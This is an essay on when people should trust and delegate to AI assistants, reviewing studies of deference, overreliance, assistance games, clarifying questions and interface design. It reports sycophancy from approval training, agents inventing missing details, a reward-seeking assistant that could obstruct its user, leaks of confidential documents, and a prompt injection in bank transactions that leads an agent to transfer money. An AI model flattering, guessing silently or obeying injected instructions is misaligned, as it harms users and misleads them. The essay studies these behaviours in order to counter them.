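Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can check. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Assistants can earn a record in the same way, for instance by repairing programs that then run. However, a provider may replace the model behind an assistant, which makes its old record less relevant. The tenant might also wait years to learn whether the assistant's advice about her lease was sound.

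### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose the tenant does have good evidence that the assistant knows much more contract law than she does. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that she should then defer, which means adopting its judgment in place of forming her own. The expert's belief should replace her own reasons about the question and not merely count as one more reason. Zagzebski adapted this from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which people should follow an authority if they will act better by doing so than by relying on their own judgment. Applied to the lease, the argument is:

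1. The tenant is more likely to be right if she believes the assistant than if she works out the answer herself.
2. If she weighs its answer against her own reasons, she will sometimes overrule it.
3. When she overrules it, she will usually be wrong.
4. So she should set her own reasons aside.

The third premise does not follow from the first. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time and the tenant 70%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the assistant is right 79% of the time, so she should normally follow it. But suppose she feels certain about a few questions and is right on 95% of them. If the assistant is still right 90% of the time on these questions, she will be right in 68% of the disagreements. She might, for example, know that her flat is in Scotland when the assistant has assumed it is in England, where the law is different.

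A defender could answer that the location of the tenant's flat lies outside the assistant's expertise, so she never had reason to defer about it. That reply covers the flat's location, but she also has to notice that the assistant's legal answer depends on it. Raz made a similar allowance for mistakes that are clear even to someone who couldn't do the work. If exactly one number in a long column has a fraction, anyone can see without adding it up that the total can't be a whole number. To catch such a mistake, the tenant has to keep using her own judgment.

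Her own reasons matter even when she should follow the assistant. In the example, an ordinary disagreement should lower her confidence in its answer from 90% to 79%, which might be enough to make her pay for a lawyer. She can't make this adjustment if she has set her reasons aside.

The first premise also needs evidence for each subject. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues that human experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices' judgments.

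In practice, people are bad at weighing an AI's advice against their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment in which giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as statistically independent of their own information, which makes agreement seem more reassuring than it is. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually best to leave a case entirely to either the AI or the radiologist. So real people might not do better by weighing the evidence than by simply deferring to the AI, although someone who weighed it perfectly would.

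### When there is no single right answer

Zagzebski's argument assumes that a question has a right answer, which the expert is more likely to reach. But there may be no single right answer to whether the tenant should accept a higher rent in return for a longer lease. Two good lawyers who agreed on every fact could give her different advice because one cared more about security and the other about money. Such a decision is a judgment call, meaning that it has more than one defensible answer.

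Researchers usually measure overreliance by checking whether people follow an assistant's wrong answers. A judgment call has no wrong answer, so researchers can instead ask whether someone would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other option. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) with 50 people who worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

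Each participant acted as an analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised advice to its members. They had data on the farms and about an hour to estimate how much the advice had raised productivity, then recommend whether to offer it to every farm or stop it. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the five judgment calls they faced:

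| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how much each group changed |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out the programme | Discontinue it |

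A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, separately for each participant and each decision. The agent had instructions, hidden from participants, to make the best honest case for that option without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. Because chance alone determined what the agent favoured, any tendency among participants to choose the same option had to come from the agent.

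On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side in 77% of decisions. Even when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

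The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend what the agent favoured, and a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time by chance alone. But the earlier decisions had already shaped the estimate on which the recommendation depended. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The exact figure might not hold in a larger group, but it is plausible that someone who has accepted an agent's way of measuring success would need little further persuasion about whether the programme succeeded.

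#### Persuaded or going along

In a study by Herdagdelen and colleagues, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Those figures do not prove that people were unaware of the agent's influence. Someone asked to justify a method will normally explain why it is good, not where she heard about it. If the agent gave her a sound argument and she understood it, she can legitimately give that argument as her own reason. But anyone who reads only her explanation will get the impression that she decided alone.

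Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Those who changed sides after hearing the agent's case seem to have been persuaded. But according to KIberblick, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions, which fits going along better. Participants could have repeated the agent's arguments in either case, since those were the ones available to them. One test would be to give the same people a similar problem a week later with no agent. People the agent had persuaded should choose its options again, while those who had gone along might not.

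Going along with the agent may have been sensible, because all the options were defensible and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. They also did better technical work with the agent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who let the agent choose how to weight the farms could have produced a sounder report than one who chose for herself and made a coding error.

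The harm falls partly on whoever receives the report. The cooperative's board would take the analyst's signature to mean that someone had considered the choices and could explain why another analyst might have chosen differently. It might also hire three analysts and take their agreement as confirmation. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so analysts who followed it would often agree because they had deferred to the same source, like the followers of Goldman's guru. An assistant that learned from the analysts' choices could likewise treat its own preferences as theirs.

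Human analysts have preferences too, but these vary from person to person. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' own beliefs about the answer were a major reason the teams' results differed. Adding an anti-immigration belief to AI agents' instructions barely changed their average estimate. This suggests that a general opinion in the instructions may affect an agent's analysis less than the specific preferences in the farming trial did, though it doesn't show that the agent's usual choices are neutral.

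The 86% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the agent had instructions to argue for one side and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. The trial used one task with invented data, and nearly a third of the participants had two years' experience or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for a difference of 72 points, but they limit what the trial shows about other kinds of expert. As 凤凰网 reports, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, although a group of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from either.

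### Finishing the work and understanding it

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied a task in which people could make a definite mistake. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes building a model with an agent to predict which employees would leave. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a reasonable substitute.

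The agent's usual solution was circular. For example, it might label everyone who worked late and attended few meetings as likely to leave, and then use the same two behaviours to predict who had that label. Such a model can appear more than 90% accurate without revealing anything about who leaves. Fifteen participants built a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed, although four counted as experts in data science. The only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists.

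People who left more to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of what they handed in. Two designers completed every required part, then scored zero on questions about how their model worked. Experts broke the task into steps and questioned the agent's output more often than novices did. They averaged 51% on understanding, compared with 22% for novices, but finished less of the task. But three of the eight experts left most of the work to the agent, and they also scored zero.

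According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the results support this only weakly. Participants with a good understanding of their work scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people. The data show a clearer conflict between finishing and understanding, though the time limit probably made it worse. Job applicants had been given several days for the same task, which might well have been enough for a careful expert to finish.

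Participants were poor judges of their own part in the work. Seven of the 12 novices were less hands-on than they had said they were, and none were more hands-on, although they had been describing their usual work rather than an unfamiliar task. People who trusted the agent more at the start were more confident in the result, but their work was no better.

Participants could read the agent's output and still miss its mistakes. One designer kept reading the agent's responses while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Another asked the agent whether its work met all the requirements, and ended up with a complete but circular model. When participants later reviewed a flawed analysis without AI, 70% objected that it left out people who had not adopted the software under study. Nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative relationship when the numbers showed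 practically none, a mistake they could catch only by comparing the conclusion with the evidence.

### Whether assistance weakens the ability to check

Using an assistant might also make people worse at checking its work over time, either because they never learn the skill or because they lose it. Most of the controlled evidence is about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant did not finish the task significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work.

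The kind of help an assistant gives seems to affect how much its users learn. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students who had used an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in a later exam without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this loss, even though it had improved practice scores more than the ordinary chatbot had. Students who can't solve a problem will usually struggle to check a solution to it too, although the two skills are different.

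Evidence that experienced people lose skills is weaker. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics started using it for other patients. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

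These studies don't show that every use of an assistant weakens judgment. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked for explanations tended to score better than those who asked only for code, though they had chosen to work that way and may have been more eager to learn. Asking questions also takes time, and half an hour may not be enough. One of the designers in Ma and colleagues' study spent the whole session asking the agent about concepts he didn't know. He built almost nothing and afterwards couldn't recall the details of its answers.

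## How an assistant learns what its user wants

A user knows more about what she wants than her assistant does, even if it has far more expertise in contract law or statistics, and she rarely tells it everything. A student who asks an assistant to email her professor about a deadline probably won't explain why she needs the date, what else she has planned that week or which remarks in her notes are private. The assistant has to fill these gaps by guessing, watching what she does or asking her.

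### Doing what she asked, or what she meant

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) treats a task as an action paired with the result it should produce. A helper can depart from either. Suppose the student tells her agent to email the professor and ask when the second draft is due. The action is sending the email, and the result is that she learns the date.

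| Level of help | What the helper does | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly the task | Emails the professor and asks for the date |
| Overhelp | The task and something more | Also asks how long the draft should be |
| Critical help | Gets the result another way | Finds the date on the course website and tells her |
| Critical overhelp | Gets the result another way and does more | Finds the date online and puts it in her calendar |
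| Hypercritical help | Serves an interest she hadn't considered, in place of the task | Sees that she can't finish in time and asks for an extension |

Critical help looks best here, since it saves the professor an email. But the student may have asked for an email because she knows the website is out of date. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a collaborative conflict, because the helper causes it by trying to help more. Poor coordination can also cause such a conflict, for instance if a teammate has already asked the professor about the length of the draft. The helper may also exceed its role, for instance by requesting an extension that would be good for the student but that she may feel only she should ask for.

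They expect most of these conflicts to end quickly, because people usually allow a helper some initiative. The student can also decide how much initiative the helper has. In closed delegation she specifies every step, and in open delegation she names only the result. People often delegate because they lack the local knowledge to specify the steps, so fully closed delegation is seldom practical.

To give literal help, an agent only needs to understand the user's words. To give critical help, it needs to know what result she wants, and to give hypercritical help, it needs to know what is good for her. An agent that knows little about its user should therefore stay close to the request.

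### Learning by watching

Maes and Kozierok described a mail agent that stored features of each message, such as the sender and the words in the subject line, along with what the user did with the message. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar stored cases, for example the nearest five, and predicted the action they best supported. Features that had predicted the user's actions well counted more toward similarity. If the student usually filed messages by sender, two messages from her professor would count as similar even if their subjects differed.

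The agent also calculated its confidence in each prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × n/N

Here n₁ is the number of close cases that support the predicted action, and d₁ is the distance to the nearest of them. n₂ and d₂ are the corresponding values for all other actions. N is the number of cases the agent consults, and n is the number of those close enough to count.

Suppose all five cases are close. The student filed four of the messages in her project folder, the nearest at distance 0.2, and deleted the fifth, at distance 0.4. The agent's confidence that she will file the new message is 1 − (0.05 ÷ 0.4), or 0.875. If the agent had seen only one similar message, the first factor would be 1 but the second would be 1/5, giving a confidence of 0.2.

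The user set two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold the agent suggested an action, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking and listed the action in a report. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the agent in the example would suggest filing the message but leave the decision to the student. She could set different thresholds for different actions, with a higher "do-it" threshold for those that are hard to undo.

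The agent learned from correction as well as observation. It recorded the right action when the user ignored a suggestion, and she could also train it with made-up messages. Brandeis University's *Agents*, course notes on a 1994 article by Maes, adds that an agent can learn from the advice of other people's agents, which could help when it has hardly seen its own user work.

Confidence thresholds are useful only if confidence is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems from simulated users. The agents became confident in most of their correct predictions and stayed unsure of almost all their wrong ones. The researchers expected agents to take longer to learn from real people, who are less consistent.

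This method predicts what the user will do, which isn't always what she would want on reflection. If the student never opens reminders from her tutor, the agent will learn to file them out of sight. The method also gives her no way to tell whether 0.9 is a sensible threshold for sending an email.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses the benefits and drawbacks of acting to set how probable a user's goal must be before an assistant acts on it. LookOut, a Microsoft program, applied this rule to email. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it opened the user's calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

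The rule needs a value, or utility, for each of four outcomes. Horvitz used a scale from 0 to 1, but the following illustrative values are easier to work with:

| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 1 | −2 |
| Agent does nothing | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are

acting: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

doing nothing: 1 − p

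The two are equal when p is 0.75, so the agent should act above that probability and do nothing below it.

Now suppose that the agent can ask the user, that asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, and that the answer reveals what the user wants. The agent will then always do the right thing, so asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. This is more than doing nothing is worth if p is above 0.10, and more than acting is worth if p is below about 0.97. The agent should therefore ask at nearly every value of p, including in many cases where it would otherwise have acted and been right.

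The range in which the agent should ask narrows as questions become more disruptive. If the user is in a meeting and an interruption lowers the value of the outcome by 0.4, the agent should ask only when the probability that the user wants the action is between 0.40 and about 0.87. Once a question lowers the value by 0.75 or more, asking is never the best choice. The range widens when a mistake would be worse. If an unwanted action is worth −10 instead of −2, and a question again lowers the value by 0.1, the agent should act without asking only when the probability is above about 0.99.

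LookOut also made its mistakes less disruptive. When it couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it opened the relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages.

Horvitz's rule resembles the one a user can apply when deciding what to delegate, except that the uncertainty is about the user's goal rather than the agent's skill. The agent's decision depends on how its designers define that goal. The students who used OpenClaw almost certainly wanted an email sent, but were much less likely to want it sent before they had seen it. An agent that applied the rule to the goal of sending the email would have sent it at once, while one that applied it to the goal of sending the email unseen would have asked first.

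### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a series of decisions as what researchers now call an assistance game. In this game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on.

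Formally, the game consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for how those actions change the state. There is also a set of possible goals, θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives the reward when the person does a_H and the machine does a_R in state s. The players start with shared probabilities for the initial state and goal, and a discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. Only the person observes θ. At each step, both players act and see what the other did. Together they try to maximise

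E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

which is the expected total of their discounted rewards.

The machine benefits from finding out what the person wants, even though nobody has told it to. Learning her goals is different from copying them. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

The person also has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

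Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains about 4 overall.

An assistant that treats everything its user does as her best attempt at the task will misread actions meant to teach it. For example, if a student writes an unusually formal email to show her assistant how to address professors, the assistant shouldn't conclude that she wants every message to sound that way.

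The definition assumes that the person knows θ and that θ stays the same. A student who hasn't decided whether she cares more about her grade or her weekend has no settled goal for the agent to discover. The agent's questions might even help her form one, which the model doesn't allow for.

### What a choice of flight reveals

To learn θ from behaviour, the machine needs a model of how people choose. In a common model, people choose each option with probability proportional to exp(utility), so they usually, but not always, choose what they prefer.

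Suppose a travel agent program offers a user a cheap flight with a stop and an expensive direct one. She cares mainly about either price or time, and the program initially assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. If she cares about price, the cheap flight has a utility of 2 and the direct one a utility of 1. If she cares about time, the utilities are reversed. She chooses the cheap flight.

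A price-sensitive user would do this with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and a time-sensitive one with probability 0.27. By Bayes' rule, the program's estimate that she is price-sensitive should be

(0.5 × 0.73) ÷ (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

A second choice of the same kind raises the estimate to 0.88. Each choice multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

How quickly the estimate rises depends on how consistently the program expects people to follow their preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption in simulations of a robot learning from demonstrations. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing. One that expected perfect behaviour also did poorly, because many goals had the same best route and it couldn't tell them apart. Robots that expected people to act well but imperfectly learned most.

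#### When the user only took the suggestion

Now suppose the program had put the cheap flight at the top of the screen under the word "Recommended", and the user always takes whatever is there. She would have chosen the cheap flight whatever her goal, so her choice doesn't show what she wants, and the estimate should stay at 0.50. A program that treats this as a free choice will still raise the estimate to 0.73, and to 0.88 after the second booking, which gives it more reason to recommend cheap flights. After four accepted suggestions, its estimate that she prefers cheap flights will be 0.98, even though her choices were no evidence of that preference.

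Most people are less passive than this. Suppose the user takes the suggestion 80% of the time without thinking and otherwise chooses for herself. The probability that she takes the cheap flight is then about 0.95 if she cares about price and 0.85 if she cares about time. One accepted suggestion should raise the assistant's estimate that she cares about price only from 0.50 to 0.53, and two should raise it to about 0.55.

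Rejecting the suggestion is much more informative. She chooses the direct flight only when she is thinking for herself, so this choice is as informative as it would have been without a recommendation. The program should raise its estimated probability that she cares about time to 0.73. An assistant that gives accepted and rejected suggestions the same weight will therefore learn too much from acceptances or too little from rejections.

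The size of the correction depends on how often people follow suggestions. They may follow them very often, like the analysts who adopted an agent's randomly assigned preferences. A program could measure this by sometimes showing the flights in random order with no recommendation. It would learn more from those choices, but the user would lose the convenience of a suggestion.

### Building a house from an unseen plan

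For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the building game Minecraft to create one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

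A standard method of learning by trial and error failed. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks made it slightly more active. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

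AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate which block belongs at each position in the house and what the person will do next. The program then simulates different series of actions, scores them using these estimates and chooses a promising one. It can dig a foundation while it knows little about the house, and leave the decorations until it knows more.

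Training an assistant requires a simulated person for it to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated builders that only maximised reward worked much faster than real people and were bad at predicting what people would do. A simulated builder that combined imitation of five real players with some planning gave better results. With this builder, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3%.

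In one study, each participant did a practice round, then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections, such as when someone broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high and it removed the remaining excess blocks.

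This shows that a machine can usefully infer a complicated goal while someone is working towards it. But the participants had a plan in front of them, so they knew exactly what their goal was, and they could undo a wrong block in one move. An email agent can't learn what the student wants in the same way, because it would have to send her professor several wrong messages to see which ones she objects to.

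### Whether language-model agents ask

Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed training chatbots with assistance games, but companies still train most language-model assistants in other ways. In several tests from 2026, researchers examined whether agents built on language models ask users questions when they need to.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the instructions for each vague or incomplete in six ways. Some versions obscured the goal, some the context, such as which file to use, and some the constraints, such as which files were off limits. The study tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's use of tools). When the goal was unclear, the agents' completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2 points, but the share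 of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73 points.

Part of that last drop comes from the scoring, which applied the same constraints even when a version left them out. Still, the drop shows why missing constraints are hard to notice. An agent that hasn't been told what to avoid can still finish the job, whereas one that hasn't been told what to produce may get stuck.

Nobody replied to the agents' questions in these tests, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a reply by replacing each run that included a question with the same agent's results under full instructions. By this estimate, replies would have allowed the agents to complete much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the constraint violations. The estimate may overstate the benefit of replies because it assumes that one question would have brought out all the missing information.

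Agents seldom ask users for clarification, and when they do, they often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

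The agents asked more often when users told them to. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, but in 16% when she had told them to go ahead. Simulated users are poor substitutes for people. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users replied 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. A low success rate after a question may therefore result from the user's answer.

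Models also differ in whether they ask too much or too little. In *LHAW* (2026), an AI judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, while Google's Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Inventing a deadline is worse than asking about it twice, because the user may never learn that the agent guessed.

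A good test has to penalise an agent for asking unnecessary questions as well as for failing to ask necessary ones, since it could otherwise get a perfect score by asking about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes three to five important facts from each task, and the agent can recover each fact only by asking specifically about it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that HiL-Bench penalises both mistakes.

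Telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. In experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models with such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. The researchers instead trained a model with a reward for each question, based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. A separate reward taught it to ask only when the request was ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026), which also trains agents to ask, reports that its agent asked a question in response to 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was necessary in 84% of all cases, vague and clear.

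Even a useful question takes some of the user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a fixed budget for interruptions, so they must decide which questions are most worth asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent with several tasks for one person. Asking early may be worthwhile because the agent can work on another task while it waits for a reply, but a question about one task uses attention that the person could have given to another.

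### Learning from approval

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training chatbots on people's ratings discourages the chatbots from asking questions, because the training usually rewards a single reply, and a reply that asks for more information may look less helpful than a confident guess. Raters can also mistakenly approve unhelpful answers, so a model can earn higher ratings by misleading them.

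Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy, can develop in the same way, even if nobody wants a flattering assistant. Suppose the student believes her draft is due on Friday when it is due on Thursday. An assistant could confirm her mistake or correct it. If 70% of people in her position approved of the confirmation, because it sounded right and they didn't check, while 60% approved of the correction, training on approval would favour the confirmation.

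*When and What to Ask* (2026) points out that people's questions often contain false beliefs, and that an assistant can reinforce these beliefs by accepting them. The paper therefore tests whether models challenge mistaken statements as well as whether they ask for missing information. Users' ratings would be a poor substitute for this test, because people may call an adviser helpful even when it is secretly promoting a worse option.

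In an assistance game, the machine uses approval as evidence of whether it has helped, not as its goal. With the figures above, users are slightly more likely to approve of a wrong confirmation than a right correction, so a machine with an accurate model of its users would learn almost nothing from the student's thanks. It would also gain nothing by flattering her, because its reward would depend on whether she handed in the draft on time.

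That advantage disappears if the machine has the wrong model of people. If it assumes people approve only of answers that help them, it will treat thanks as proof of success and learn to flatter, just as it learned a false preference from flights it had recommended itself. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having a second language model, which is given the user's real task, judge whether the assistant completed it. This would make it harder for the assistant to gain by fooling the user, although both models might be mistaken about the same things.

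### When an assistant believes its user

The assistant can easily correct a date the student gets wrong if it can look the date up, but it often can't check what she tells it. She may write that the professor has already agreed to an extension, or that she has deleted the old version of a file. The assistant has to believe some claims like these to be useful, but it would be easy to exploit if it believed all of them.

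*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) studies this as the assistant's trust in the user. It adapts the definition of trust by Mayer and colleagues, so that an assistant trusts a user when it acts on a claim that it can't verify and that could turn out to be false. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't require the assistant to feel anything. An assistant can also distrust the student's claim and still help her. If she says that she has deleted the old file, a trusting assistant might upload the new one straight away, while a distrustful one might upload it under a different name.

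The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to create 2,000 conversations, each with two possible replies. Both replies completed the user's request, but only one relied on a claim the user had made. The claims tested the assistant's trust in the user's ability, benevolence or integrity. For six openly available models, the researchers then learned a pattern of numbers that would make the trusting reply more likely when added to a model's internal activity, and less likely when subtracted. In new conversations, adding the pattern made all six models rely more on users' claims, and subtracting it made them rely less on those claims.

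The same pattern changed how agents responded to a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. In one test, a user asked an agent how much she had spent in a month, and her list of bank transactions contained a hidden request to transfer money. The agent sent the money when trust was turned up, but when trust was turned down, it pointed out the request and answered her question. Across many such attacks on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, turning trust down to the lowest level tested reduced the success rate from 34% to 7%.

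This protection came from making the agent distrust what its tools returned. Lowering its trust only in the user's messages left the attacks as successful as before. An agent therefore needs to track who wrote what. If the student's meeting notes contain the line "send this to the whole class", a teammate may have written it for someone else, so it is weak evidence of what she wants, unlike a request she typed into the chat herself.

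Lowering trust moderately barely affected most models' performance on harmless tasks, but lowering it further made some of them overly cautious and less useful. Raising trust made most models more willing to carry out harmful requests. It also made them more likely to leak confidential documents when an outsider asked for them, but no more likely to commit blackmail, which nobody had asked them to do. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the pattern mainly affects whether a model acts on what others ask.

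The pattern may include more than trust, since a model that accepts claims more readily might have become more agreeable or less inclined to express doubt. The researchers compared the pattern with others that earlier work had linked to sycophancy and refusal, and found little overlap. Changing those other patterns also didn't have the same effects on safety. But a language model wrote the conversations and another judged most of the replies, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real users' claims.

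## Designing assistants for well-founded trust

Users can trust an assistant too much or too little. Designers should therefore aim for people to trust it with the tasks it does well and hold back on the others, which is different from raising trust overall. Suppose 80% of users trust an agent's good plans and 80% also trust its bad ones. A more polished screen that raised both figures to 90% would lead more people to trust bad plans. A screen that kept trust in good plans at 80% and cut trust in bad plans to 40% would protect users better, although average trust would fall.

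Companies that sell agents have some reason to prefer a polished interface. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Users benefit from giving an agent more autonomy only on tasks where it can be trusted with it.

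Milewski and Lewis described controls that a delegator can use before, during and after a task. A manager can agree on a plan, check the work in progress and review the result. Each control takes time, so it is worth using only if it prevents enough harm.

### Before the task: plans and permissions

An agent can show the user its plan before it does anything. If the student whose agent emailed her professor had seen "send the message" in its plan, she could have deleted that step.

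*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether plans help people decide when to trust an agent. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation, with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the agent's plans were good and three had faults. In the plan for two currency exchanges, for example, one step contained two actions. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of the exchanges.

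Half the participants could edit the plans by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Separately, half could supervise the agent as it worked by approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Faulty | 89% | 0% |
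| Credit card payment | Faulty | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Faulty | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. He and colleagues suggest that people found the faulty plans plausible because they were clear, logical and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

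The researchers scored trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. Across the four groups, 3% to 27% of participants met this standard on the imperfect plans, compared with 75% to 97% on the perfect ones. The scores are a little unfair to the participants because they ignore how well the agent carried out each plan. Trusting the imperfect credit card plan counted as wrong, although the agent usually completed that payment correctly. Participants who trusted the perfect plan for Japan were scored as right, even though the agent nearly always went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

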